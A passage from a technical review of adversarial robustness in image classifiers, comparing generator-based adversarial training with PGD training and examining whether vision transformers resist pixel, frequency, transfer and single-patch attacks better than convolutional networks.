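One possible reason for the gap between 0.01% and 44.28% is that Wang and Yu tested their classifier too gently. Baytaş and Deb (2021), in *Robustness-via-Synthesis*, show how misleading a ten-step attack can be. Their generator receives only random noise, and they train it to push the classifier's internal representation of perturbed images away from that of clean ones. They tested the resulting wide residual network at 8/255 and compared it with published results for the PGD-trained classifier of Mądry and colleagues:

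| Attack | Noise-only generator | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.17% | 87.25% |
| FGSM | 79.99% | 62.64% |
| PGD-10 | 65.24% | 47.33% |
| PGD-20 | 57.50% | 45.91% |
| PGD-100 | 48.62% | 45.29% |
| Carlini-Wagner, 100 steps | 27.54% | 46.54% |

The Carlini-Wagner attack raises a wrong class's score above the right one's, instead of raising the cross-entropy loss. The generator-trained classifier was 18 points ahead of the PGD-trained one under PGD-10 but 19 points behind under this attack, while the PGD-trained classifier's own result hardly changed. Wang and Yu's 44.28% might have fallen in the same way if they had tested beyond PGD-10.

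However, a weak attack is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The same PGD-10 attack reduced the accuracy of Wang and Yu's ordinary classifier to 1.32%, so it would also have sharply reduced the accuracy of any other classifier with no robustness, unless that classifier's gradients were misleading.

Gradient masking could have had that effect, though the published results contain no obvious sign of it. PGD was stronger than FGSM and every transfer attack that Wang and Yu tried, as one would expect without masking. But Baytaş and Deb's classifier passed the same checks, keeping more than 70% accuracy under transferred PGD attacks, and still fell to 27.54% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Wang and Yu did not try longer attacks, gradient-free attacks or unlimited budgets, so masking may have inflated their result. It can't explain the 0.01%, because masking can only make a result higher.

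The size of the classifier is a weaker explanation. Wang and Yu's wide network kept 49.55% accuracy after training against an image-only generator, so this kind of generator can work with a large classifier. However, widening the network added 19 points with PGD training and only 5 with the generator. The wide network's 60.15% after PGD training is hard to reconcile with the 47.33% that Baytaş and Deb list for Mądry and colleagues' classifier, so the wide-network figures may be too high for both methods.

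The balance between generator and classifier training is the explanation that best fits the results. Wang and Yu trained the generator for five steps per classifier step, while Jiang and colleagues trained it for one. Jiang and colleagues' classifier was as accurate on clean inputs as an ordinary classifier, which suggests that their generator rarely produced difficult examples. They themselves attributed their results to unstable training.

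Zhao and colleagues also took only one step per generator, but they set the classifier's learning rate to half that of the generators so that the generators could keep up. They trained with a budget of 16/255, twice the usual size. Their image-only generators produced some robustness, so extra generator steps aren't necessary if something else holds the classifier back. This is an inference from three different set-ups, and confirming it would require varying only the balance between generator and classifier on a single network.

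### Gradient-fed generators

Jiang and colleagues got much better results when the generator also received the gradient. They tested each classifier with five random seeds and reported the worst result. The table gives robust accuracy at 0.031 under PGD with 20 and 100 steps, and the time for one pass through the CIFAR-10 training set on a single graphics card:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 20 steps | CIFAR-10, 100 steps | CIFAR-100, 20 steps | CIFAR-100, 100 steps | Seconds per epoch |
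|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.30% | 47.04% | – | 23.75% | 22.06% | 1,311 |
| Generator, image only | 94.53% | 0.01% | – | – | – | 294 |
| Generator, image and gradient | 85.84% | 51.17% | 47.72% | 28.67% | 26.69% | 618 |
| Generator, two steps | 85.35% | 54.32% | 52.12% | 31.03% | 29.75% | 805 |

An ordinary epoch took 107 seconds. Over 100 epochs, PGD training would take about 36 hours, compared with 17 hours for the gradient-fed generator and 22 for the two-step version.

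The CIFAR-10 comparison is flawed because Jiang and colleagues copied the 47.04% from Mądry and colleagues instead of training their own baseline, and they gave no baseline figure under 100 steps. Baytaş and Deb list 45.29% for PGD-100, which can serve as a rough substitute, although the step size differs. Compared with that figure, the one-step generator led PGD training by about 2 points and the two-step version by about 7. The CIFAR-100 results are more convincing because Jiang and colleagues trained the baseline themselves on the same network. In those results, the two-step generator led by more than 7 points under both attacks.

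Jiang and colleagues also checked for gradient masking more carefully than Wang and Yu did. More PGD steps and larger budgets made the attack stronger, and a large enough budget brought its success rate to 100%. Transfer attacks were weaker than white-box attacks. When they tried 100,000 random perturbations on each image, the two-step classifier still had 83.10% accuracy. Its accuracy against the generator that trained it was 52.71%, almost the same as against PGD with 100 steps, which is good evidence that the generator had become a strong attacker.

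Jiang and colleagues got a less reassuring result when they repeated the experiment with their faster generator, which shrinks the image in its middle layers. With gradient input, the classifier's accuracy was 53.02% under PGD with 20 steps but only 42.72% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. With the main generator, the Carlini-Wagner attack was the weaker of the two, and accuracy under it was 53.5%. A classifier can therefore lose about 10 points when the attacker changes the loss function, and testing with more PGD steps won't reveal this.

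Jiang and colleagues' highest figures deserve the most caution. They combined a gradient-fed generator with adversarial interpolation training, Zhang and Xu's method, which perturbs each image towards the features of another image and adjusts its label. The resulting classifier kept 79.20% accuracy under PGD with 100 steps (PGD-100), far above the 52.12% they reached with the two-step generator alone. But Zhang and Xu had reported 73.00% under PGD-100 for their method without a generator, and Croce and Hein measured at most 37.54% for it. The generator may have improved on the original method, but if PGD overestimated the original's robustness by 35 points, the 79.20% isn't a credible measure of robustness.

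Zhao and colleagues fed their generators the sign of the gradient and agreed that this helped. Under PGD at 16/255, both kinds of gradient-fed generator produced classifiers with a little over 20% accuracy, above the image-only results. With a wider generator and 100 epochs of training, the classifier kept the following accuracy:

| L∞ budget | PGD-100 | PGD-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 57.41% | 57.33% |
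| 8/255 | 45.6% | 45.28% |
| 16/255 | 23.71% | 23.31% |

The extra 900 steps made almost no difference, so PGD had probably reached its limit. Zhao and colleagues tried no other strong L∞ attack. The 45% is a large improvement on an ordinary classifier, which fell to about 0%. But they didn't train the same classifier against PGD for these tests, so it's unclear whether training with the generator worked better or worse than PGD training would have. The 47% reported by Mądry and colleagues isn't a fair comparison, because it comes from a different network.

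The classifier also overfitted badly, with clean accuracy above 90% on the training images but only about 70% on the test images. Ordinary training gave about 81% on both. Zhao and colleagues were already using dropout and two generators to reduce overfitting, and adding weight penalties hardly helped. They suspected that the generators' perturbed images follow a different distribution from real ones and shift the classifier's decision boundaries, but they didn't test this.

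### Catastrophic overfitting

Training against a weak attacker can also fail without the training loss showing it. In catastrophic overfitting, a classifier trained on FGSM examples stays accurate under FGSM while its accuracy under PGD collapses, sometimes to nearly zero. FGSM always uses the full perturbation budget, so the classifier only has to answer correctly for perturbations of that size.

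Suppose the loss on an image is 0.2 without a perturbation, 3 halfway along the FGSM direction and 0.1 at the full budget. FGSM steps over the peak and lands where the loss is 0.1, so the classifier appears robust. PGD takes smaller steps and can stop near the peak, where the classifier gives the wrong answer. A classifier can develop this loss shape during FGSM training because the shape lowers the training loss as effectively as robustness would.

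A gradient-fed generator could fail in the same way by learning to copy FGSM. A tanh output layer may make this more likely. Baytaş and Deb observed that tanh drove most values of the perturbation to exactly −1 or 1, which means the generator changes most input values by the full budget, as FGSM does. They clipped the output instead of using tanh to get more varied perturbations.

Zhao and colleagues saw a mild version of this pattern when they trained for 200 and 300 epochs instead of 100. Accuracy under FGSM rose slightly, while accuracy under PGD-100 fell, most clearly at 16/255. They suspected that the generator had settled on the one-step gradient direction and stopped finding better ones. They also considered that the classifier might keep adapting to the latest perturbations and lose its resistance to earlier ones. PGD accuracy didn't collapse, so this isn't full catastrophic overfitting,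 but someone who monitored only FGSM accuracy would stop training at the wrong time.

The classifier that Jiang and colleagues trained with their faster, image-only generator probably never became robust, which seems to be a different problem from catastrophic overfitting. Its accuracy was 28.44% under FGSM and 0.01% under PGD. Catastrophic overfitting can produce a similar gap, but Wang and Yu's ordinary classifier also had one, with 57.31% under FGSM and 1.32% under PGD.

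One-step training can produce a robust classifier. In 2020, Wong and colleagues trained one with FGSM from a random starting point inside the perturbation budget. Croce and Hein measured its robust accuracy at about 43%, close to the 44.04% they found for Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained classifier. Randomised FGSM is therefore an important alternative to generators, since it also takes little compute and doesn't require training a second network.

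### Under L2 budgets

Zhao and colleagues included a PGD-trained classifier in their L2 tests. They trained with a budget of 64/255 and tested with 1,000 steps of PGD. At a test budget of 128/255, the generator-trained classifier had about 60% accuracy, the PGD-trained one about 40% and the ordinary one about 10%.

However, Zhao and colleagues found that their classifier was not robust to a stronger attack, the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner, which searches for a small perturbation that changes the label. Their own generator also fooled the classifier more often than PGD did. They attributed this to gradient masking, which they considered a common problem for gradient attacks under L2 budgets. If PGD misses perturbations that other attacks find, the 60% measured with PGD overestimates the classifier's robustness, and the 20-point lead over PGD training is weak evidence that the generator-trained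 classifier is more robust.

In this experiment, the generator performed almost as well as the Carlini-Wagner attack. Zhao and colleagues therefore suspected that the classifier, a shallow network, had too little capacity to learn from the perturbations it received.

### How far behind the best defences?

The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison had a robust accuracy of 59.53% under AutoAttack at 8/255, with 89.69% clean accuracy. The two-step classifier of Jiang and colleagues was about 7 points lower in robust accuracy, that of Zhao and colleagues about 14, and Wang and Yu's small network about 15. These differences understate the gap, because the figures for the GAN-based classifiers come from PGD alone. Later defences can only have raised the 2020 record, so the gap to today's best result is at least this large.

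AutoAttack would probably widen the gap. It lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained classifier by 3 points from the 47.04% measured under PGD. Croce and Hein also tested a classifier that Jang and colleagues trained against a generator in 2019. The generator receives the image, the gradient and random noise, and perturbs the image repeatedly. Baytaş and Deb report that this classifier's published accuracy was 38.39% under PGD-100 and 37.75% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Croce and Hein measured at most 34.96% under AutoAttack, about 9 points below Mądry and colleagues' classifier.

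Some of the gap comes from network size rather than the generators. Wang and Yu's main network and Zhao and colleagues' classifier were both small, and Wang and Yu's PGD training gained 19 points from a wider network alone.

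## Are transformers harder to fool than convolutional networks?

The generators in the studies above learned to attack convolutional classifiers. If transformers were much harder to fool to begin with, those results would be a poor guide to how transformers behave. In 2021, several research groups compared the two designs using models with no adversarial training and reached opposite conclusions. Much of the disagreement comes from perturbation size. Vision transformers are often harder to fool when the attacker can change each colour value by less than one level out of 255. At the larger perturbations researchers use to test defences, both designs misclassify almost every image.

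### An advantage at tiny budgets

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, found ViTs more robust than convolutional networks. They took classifiers that other developers had already trained for ImageNet and attacked each one on 1,000 test images. The table gives some of their results under AutoAttack at three L∞ budgets, with the most robust model at 0.001 first. S, B and L stand for small, base and large, and 16 is the width of a patch in pixels:

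| Model | Budget 0.001 | Budget 0.003 | Budget 0.01 | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 48.1% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 77.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | 46.6% | 8.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 39.8% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 75.7% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 34.5% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 73.8% |
| VGG16 | 16.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 71.6% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 15.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.7% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 13.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 77.6% |
| Swin-S | 7.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 81.8% |

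ViT-S/16 and ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet, have the same clean accuracy, which makes them easy to compare under attack. At a perturbation size of 0.001, the ViT's accuracy is 35 percentage points higher. The gap shrinks to 6 points at 0.003, and at 0.01 neither model labels any image correctly.

A budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level, so saving the attacked picture as an ordinary image file would round the perturbation away. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is 31 times larger. The attacker needs a bigger perturbation for the ViT than for the ResNeXt, but less than one brightness level is enough to fool the ViT on more than nine out of ten images it would otherwise get right.

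Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, found no advantage for ViTs over ordinary ResNets or Big Transfer models (BiT), which are ResNets pre-trained on a much larger dataset. They used perturbation budgets of 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.062 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, PGD reduced ViT-L/16's accuracy from 99.1% to 1.2% and ResNet-164's from 93.8% to 0%. The Carlini-Wagner attack and APGD, one of the PGD versions in AutoAttack, reduced every model's accuracy to 0% on both datasets. This is consistent with Shao and colleagues' results, in which accuracy reaches zero at a third of the smaller budget.

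Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, agreed with Shao and colleagues, but their own PGD results don't support a general advantage. They used 1,000 ImageNet images that all ten models labelled correctly. PGD at 4/255 fooled ViT-S/16 on 99.9% of them, ViT-L/16 on 98.8% and ResNet-50 on 98.7%. At 1/255, ViT-S/16 did better than the ResNets, but ViT-B/16 did worse.

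Aldahdooh and colleagues' case for ViTs is stronger under the L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which succeeded less often on ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 than on the other models. Their case is weaker for L0 attacks, which limit how many pixels the attacker changes. The L0 attack fooled every model on every image, so they compared how much it distorted the images. It changed more pixels for the convolutional networks than for the ViTs, so the convolutional networks were harder to fool by the L0 measure.

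Which design is more robust can depend on the perturbation budget. *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) tested DeiTs, which are ViTs trained with a recipe that needs no data beyond ImageNet. Under PGD, DeiTs were more robust than ResNeXts at a budget of 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255.

### How much comes from training?

The models that Shao and colleagues compared differ in size and training data as well as architecture. ViT-S/16 has 49 million weights and was pre-trained on 14 million images, while ResNeXt-50 has 25 million weights and was trained only on ImageNet. Shao and colleagues chose ready-made models because a single training recipe could suit one design better than the other.

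Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, considered such comparisons unfair. They trained DeiT-S, a small transformer with 22 million weights, and ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 25 million, on ImageNet for 100 epochs. DeiT-S reached 76.8% accuracy on clean images and ResNet-50 reached 76.9%. Under AutoAttack with a maximum perturbation of 0.001, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 17.8%. At 4/255, both fell to 0%.

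The gap at 0.001 is therefore 4 points instead of 35. Even those 4 points may not come from the architecture, because the training methods still differed. DeiT-S used AdamW, an optimiser that suits transformers, and three strong kinds of data augmentation. ResNet-50 used ordinary gradient descent and none of that augmentation.

Bai and colleagues did match the augmentation in a test with patch attacks, which can make large changes but only to small areas of an image. Their attack pasted four textured patches over at most 10% of the image. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. They then retrained ResNet-50 with CutMix, one of DeiT's augmentations, which replaces part of a training image with a piece of another. This raised its accuracy under attack to 49.1%, and adding a second augmentation raised it to 52.4%. The training recipe accounts for the whole gap in this test. Their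 other evidence that the two designs are equally robust comes from adversarially trained models, where ResNet-50 caught up after adopting the transformer's activation function.

Training can matter more than the choice between the two designs. Shao and colleagues measured 43.1% accuracy at 0.001 for a ready-made DeiT-S, almost twice what Bai and colleagues found for their own DeiT-S. The ready-made model's developers had trained it partly to imitate a convolutional network, a technique called distillation, and the standard DeiT recipe runs for 300 epochs instead of 100. Shao and colleagues also tested a ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. Its accuracy was 59.8% at 0.001, compared with 39.8% for the usual ViT-B/16, but fell to 0.1% at 0.01.

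Pre-training doesn't seem to explain the ViTs' lead. A ResNet-50 pre-trained on 940 million images kept only 8.1% at 0.001, less than the ResNeXt-50 with no pre-training, while the ready-made DeiT-S did well without any extra images. Tang and colleagues found that pre-training on a larger version of ImageNet made both designs less robust to their combined attacks. Size doesn't seem to explain the lead either, since VGG16 kept only 16.7% with 138 million weights, compared with the DeiT-S's 22 million.

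Tang and colleagues still found an advantage for transformers after aligning the training of 49 architectures. Each trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs with the same basic augmentation, and only the optimiser differed. The five most robust models under AutoAttack were all transformers. Tang and colleagues also calculated a worst-case score, which credits a model only when it withstands every attack they tried. With the smallest perturbation budgets (0.5/255 for L∞ attacks), ViT-B/16 scored 22.3% and a wide ResNet scored 9.6%. With the middle budgets (2/255 for L∞), the ViT's score fell to 0.06%.

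Identical training settings still skew the comparison, however. ViT-B/16 reached only 66.7% clean accuracy under them. With the stronger augmentation that ViTs normally receive, its clean accuracy rose to 75.1%, but its worst-case score at the smallest budgets fell to 18.7%. A fair comparison therefore depends on whether the researcher wants to train both designs with the same recipe or each with its best one. Either way, an undefended ViT has almost no robustness at 2/255.

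Weak attacks can also make the comparison misleading. Under FGSM on CIFAR-10, Mahmood and colleagues measured 85.2% accuracy for the larger BiT model, 56.3% for ViT-L/16 and 29.0% for ResNet-164. But PGD reduced the BiT model, a pre-trained convolutional network, to 0%. Tang and colleagues likewise found ViTs more robust than ResNets under AutoAttack but less robust under FGSM.

### Fine detail and high frequencies

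An image's coarse patterns, such as a bright sky above dark ground, are called low frequencies, and its fine patterns, such as edges and texture, are called high frequencies. Shao and colleagues proposed that convolutional networks learn to rely more than ViTs on fine patterns that happen to occur with certain labels. If so, high-frequency noise would disturb a ViT less.

They tested this by computing a PGD perturbation for each model and splitting it by frequency with the discrete cosine transform, which expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns. They then added only the lowest or only the highest frequencies to the image. At a budget of 0.01, the models had the following accuracy:

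| Model | Clean | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | Whole perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 55.8% | 33.4% | 0.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2% | 50.2% | 47.5% | 1.8% |
| ViT-B/16 with ResNet features | 84.0% | 79.0% | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 73.8% | 60.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7% | 76.4% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6% | 59.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% |

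When a perturbation contains only high frequencies, ResNeXt-50 misclassifies almost every image, whereas ViT-B/16 still labels a third of them correctly. A ViT that takes its tokens from a ResNet loses most of this resistance, although its clean accuracy is higher. Low-frequency perturbations sometimes affect the transformer more, lowering ViT-B/16's accuracy by about 20 points and ConvNeXt-S's by only 6.

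Comparing the two middle columns for a single model is less informative. The low-frequency filter kept a block of 32 × 32 values out of 224 × 224, or about 2%, while the high-frequency filter kept about 73%. The filtering also took place after the attack. If PGD had concentrated much of the perturbation against a ViT in frequencies that the filter removed, the remainder would be weak even if an attack designed for high frequencies could succeed.

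JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, offers separate evidence. When Aldahdooh and colleagues compressed images after a PGD attack at 4/255, ResNet-50's error rate fell from 98.7% to 27.9%, but ViT-B/16's fell only from 99.5% to 90.2%. Compression had removed much more of what fooled the ResNet than of what fooled the ViT. It is not a real defence for either, because an attack that accounted for such processing raised ResNet-50's error rate back to 85.4%. Their plots of the perturbations by frequency fit the frequency account less well, since the perturbations for ResNet were concentrated at low frequencies, while those for ViTs were spread across the whole range.

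It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from attention. MLP-Mixer divides the image into patches like a ViT but has no attention, and it kept 34.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.001, more than twice as much as ConvNeXt-S. Swin uses attention, but only within small windows of the image, and it kept 7.9%. Tang and colleagues also found that Swin behaved more like a convolutional network than like other transformers. They suspected that this was because of its local windows and layered structure, which resemble convolutional designs.

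### Attacks on the low frequencies

If convolutional networks depend more on fine detail, the usual pixel attacks may give ViTs an unfair advantage. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2022) tests this with an attack that can change an image's frequencies directly. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The attack changes the magnitudes, the phases or the pixels. Each version takes up to 1,000 search steps to raise the classifier's loss while keeping the L2 difference between the original and altered images small.

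Of the three attacks, the pixel attack was strongest against ResNets and the phase attack was strongest against ViTs and Swin. When the attacks succeeded often, transformers were at least as robust as ResNets under the pixel attack but less robust under the other two. The phase attack mainly distorted high frequencies against ResNet-50 and low frequencies against transformers.

Kim and colleagues then optimised the phase attack within a single frequency band, which avoids the problem of filtering a finished perturbation. The high-frequency attack was more effective than the full-range attack against ResNet-50, but it was the least effective version against ViT-B. These results are better evidence that ViTs resist fine noise, and they also show a weakness that standard pixel attacks can miss.

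Another experiment combined the magnitudes of one image with the phases of a second. ViT-B gave the second image's label to 33.9% of the combined images, and ResNet-50 gave it to 2.0%. Phase carries much of the information about where shapes are, so a network that depends more on phase is likely to lose more accuracy when an attacker alters it.

The result also depends on the size of the perturbation, which Kim and colleagues measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio. A higher ratio means the attacked image is closer to the original. Above about 45 to 50 decibels, where pixels typically change by roughly one brightness level, ViTs were about as robust as ResNets under the magnitude and phase attacks. Training also affected which attack worked best. The pixel attack was especially effective against a DeiT-S distilled from a convolutional network, while a DeiT-S without distillation, like the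 other transformers, was more vulnerable to the phase attack.

### Do attacks transfer between the two designs?

Mahmood and colleagues also tested transfer attacks. For each pair of models, they used 1,000 images that both labelled correctly. They tried FGSM, PGD and a version of PGD with momentum, and reported whichever transferred best. These are the shares of CIFAR-10 images that fooled the target, at a budget of 0.031:

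| Source of the perturbation | ViT-L/16 | BiT-101x3 | ResNet-164 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 89.6% | 44.7% | 14.8% |
| BiT-101x3 | 13.7% | 100.0% | 9.3% |
| ResNet-164 | 5.0% | 11.2% | 85.7% |

Where the source and target are the same model, the source is a separately trained copy. Perturbations made for a ResNet rarely fool the ViT, so a developer can't assume that a generator trained against a convolutional classifier would produce useful training examples for a transformer. But the table also shows poor transfer between BiT and ResNet, which are both convolutional, so the difference between attention and convolution can't be the only cause of poor transfer.

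Attacks made against vision transformers (ViTs) fool convolutional networks more often than the reverse. On ImageNet, perturbations made against ViT-L/16 fooled ResNet-50 on 43.7% of images, while those made against ResNet-50 fooled ViT-L/16 on 18.8%. Shao and colleagues found the same asymmetry with FGSM, and Aldahdooh and colleagues found it with black-box attacks. Shao and colleagues argued that the high-frequency noise that fools a convolutional network tends to be specific to that network, whereas an attack on a ViT has to alter broader, lower-frequency patterns that other models also use.

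Mahmood and colleagues used poor transfer as a defence by combining ViT-L/16 with a large BiT model and choosing one of them at random for each input. ImageNet perturbations prepared using only the ViT fool it every time but fool the BiT model only 26.3% of the time. The attacker's expected success rate is the average of the two, about 63%, so the ensemble would appear to have 37% robust accuracy even though neither model has any robustness on its own.

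The ensemble worked well against black-box attackers. One attack sent up to 10,000 queries per image and used only the returned labels. Under this attack, the ensemble's robust accuracy exceeded a single model's by 66.5 points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet. Some of that gain may come from the random choice, because the same query can return different labels and mislead the search. A second attacker had all of the CIFAR-10 training data and trained a substitute ViT on the ensemble's answers. The ensemble kept 57% accuracy, 26.2 points more than a single model. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 98.2%, so the protection barely reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

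Perturbations made for one design often fail on the other, but an attacker with white-box access to both models can get around this defence by using their gradients together. Mahmood and colleagues' attack adds the two gradients at every step, after weighting the ViT's gradient by its attention map. It succeeded against the ensemble 74.0% of the time on CIFAR-10, 84.4% on CIFAR-100 and 91.8% on ImageNet.

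## What can an attacker exploit in attention?

An attacker who changes one image patch can alter how much attention weight it receives from every other token, which is not possible with convolution. Attackers exploit this best by making a large change to one small part of the image, and ViTs are often less robust to such changes than convolutional networks.

### How one token reaches the others

Changing one token changes its value, its key and its query. The new value alters what the token contributes to every other token's average. The new key alters its score with every query, so its weight in each average may rise or fall. The new query affects only the token's own average. Because the weights in each average add up to 1, any weight the changed token gains comes from the other tokens in the image.

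Suppose four tokens have equal attention scores, so each gets a weight of 0.25. If an attacker raises one token's score by 4, its weight becomes e⁴/(e⁴ + 3), or about 0.95, and the other three share the remaining 0.05. The output is then almost entirely that token's value vector.

The longer the sequence, the more an attacker must raise a token's score to give it the same attention weight. In a ViT with 196 patches and a class token, raising one of 197 equal scores by 4 gives that token a weight of only 0.22, and reaching 0.95 takes a rise of about 8.2. But the attacker has many attention operations to target, since ViT-B has 12 layers and each runs several in parallel, called heads, with their own learned weights. The attacker also doesn't need to redirect every token's attention, because the prediction depends on the class token.

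### How fast can the output change?

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number K such that changing the input by some amount never changes the output by more than K times that amount. A convolutional network has a finite Lipschitz constant, and multiplying the norms of its weight matrices gives an upper bound, though often a very loose one. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

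The proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number and the score is the product of two tokens. If the first token is 0, all its scores are 0, so its output is the mean of the N tokens. When that token moves slightly, its output changes at a rate equal to the variance of the tokens plus 1/N. This rate is 67 for the tokens 0, 10 and −10, and 6,667 for 0, 100 and −100. Spreading the tokens further apart raises the rate without limit.

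A real transformer doesn't receive such inputs, because pixel values have a fixed range and a normalisation step rescales each token before it enters attention. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, showed that the Lipschitz constant is then finite and grows at most as √n, where n is the number of tokens. They measured growth of about n^(1/4) in BERT and GPT-2 on ordinary text. They reached √n growth by constructing the inputs to the attention layer directly, which an attacker who controls only the words or pixels may not be able to do.

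The missing global bound therefore doesn't make transformers easier to fool than convolutional networks, which have a finite Lipschitz constant and still fail completely at ordinary perturbation budgets. Normalisation doesn't make attention safe either because, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih pointed out, knowing that the constant is finite is little help if it is very large.

Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derived a bound for a given input that also depends on how the tokens distribute their attention:

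‖J‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ( ‖P‖ + 2 · ‖X‖² · ‖A‖ · maxᵢ ‖diag(pᵢ) − pᵢpᵢᵀ‖ )

J contains the derivatives of one head's output with respect to the tokens X. W is the matrix that produces the values, and A combines the query and key matrices. P holds the attention weights, with one row pᵢ for each token. The last factor measures how quickly the weights respond to a change in the scores. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when two tokens share all the weight equally. In the four-token example, it falls from 0.25 before the attack to about 0.07 after it. The weights are therefore hard to move once one token dominates, and also when attention is spread evenly over many tokens. Yudin and colleagues turned this factor into a training penalty and reported better robustness on CIFAR and on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet.

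*PatchGuard* (2025), which uses ViTs to find anomalies in images, seems to conflict with this by arguing that concentrated attention makes an attack easier. In its test on brain scans, a ViT lost less accuracy under PGD on images where its last layer spread attention more widely. The term ‖P‖ in Yudin and colleagues' bound may explain the difference. If all 197 tokens put their full weight on the same token, ‖P‖ is √197, or about 14, compared with 1 for uniform attention. When attention is this concentrated, the weights hardly respond to small changes, but an attacker who controls that one token controls every output.

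Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih also proposed a form of attention with a finite Lipschitz constant for inputs of any size. It replaces the dot product with the negative squared L2 distance between query and key, and uses the same weight matrix for both. Each token's key then equals its own query, so the token gives itself a score of 0, the highest possible. Another token can at best match that score, so it can never receive more than half of the first token's attention in one head, a limit that dot-product attention lacks.

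L2 attention sacrificed little performance in the language-modelling tests. With a fixed learning rate, its best test loss was 1.008, compared with 1.017 for dot-product attention, which failed to train beyond 10 layers. The tests measured prediction and stability, so they don't show how much L2 attention would help against an attacker.

### Attacks with a single patch

A patch attack usually puts no limit on the pixel values inside the patch, so a person can see the change. An attacker could print a patch and stick it on a road sign.

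Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) argued in *Give Me Your Attention* that ordinary gradient attacks make poor use of attention. The gradient through an attention layer has two parts, one through the attention weights and one through the values. In the ViTs and DeiTs they examined, the part through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller, because the softmax responds so little once a few tokens dominate. Attacks such as PGD therefore mostly change what the tokens contain and treat the attention weights as almost fixed.

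The Attention-Fool attack adds a second loss, computed from the scores before the softmax to avoid the vanishing gradient. This loss rewards raising the patch's score with every query, or with the class token's query alone. The attack combines the loss across all heads and layers using a smooth maximum, which favours large changes in a few heads over small changes in all of them.

Lovisotto and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images with a patch of 16 × 16 pixels in the top left corner, which replaces exactly one token. The patch covers 0.5% of an image 224 pixels wide and 0.17% of one 384 pixels wide. The table gives accuracy after 250 PGD steps. The last column uses the version that targets the class token, and T stands for tiny:

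| Model | No attack | PGD | PGD with momentum | Momentum and attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 55.1% | 49.0% | – |
| ViT-T | 73.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 86.4% | 31.2% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-T | 69.4% | 19.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 36.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384 pixels | 82.0% | 58.8% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

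An attacker who controls one token out of 196 can make ViT-B misclassify almost every image, but much of the drop in accuracy doesn't depend on the attention loss. Adding momentum to PGD, a general improvement that smooths the gradient across steps, lowered ViT-B's accuracy by 10 points, and the attention loss then removed the remaining 3. On DeiT-B at 384 pixels, the attention loss made only a 1-point difference. The comparison with ResNet-50 also depends on placing the patch in the corner, and Lovisotto and colleagues noted that a patch in the centre could hurt a convolutional network more.

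Their results on DETR, an object detector that feeds the output of a convolutional network into a transformer, are better evidence that misdirected attention causes the harm. They used 100 images and measured mean average precision, a standard detection score out of 100. A 64 × 64 pixel patch made with the ordinary loss covered less than 0.64% of the image and lowered one large version's score from 54.4 to 31.8. When they dropped that loss and attacked only the attention in the transformer's first layer, the score fell to 2.1. They ignored detections that mostly overlapped the patch, so the patch was suppressing detections of objects elsewhere in the image. Attacking attention alone had a much weaker effect on the smallest version, leaving a score of 29.5.

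Training seems to create the conditions for these attacks. An attacker can move a key further when the combined query and key matrix stretches its input more. In ViT-B's first layer, the largest stretch rose from 0.8 at random initialisation to 61 after training. In DeiT-B's first layer, it was 175 after training.

### When are ViTs the weaker design?

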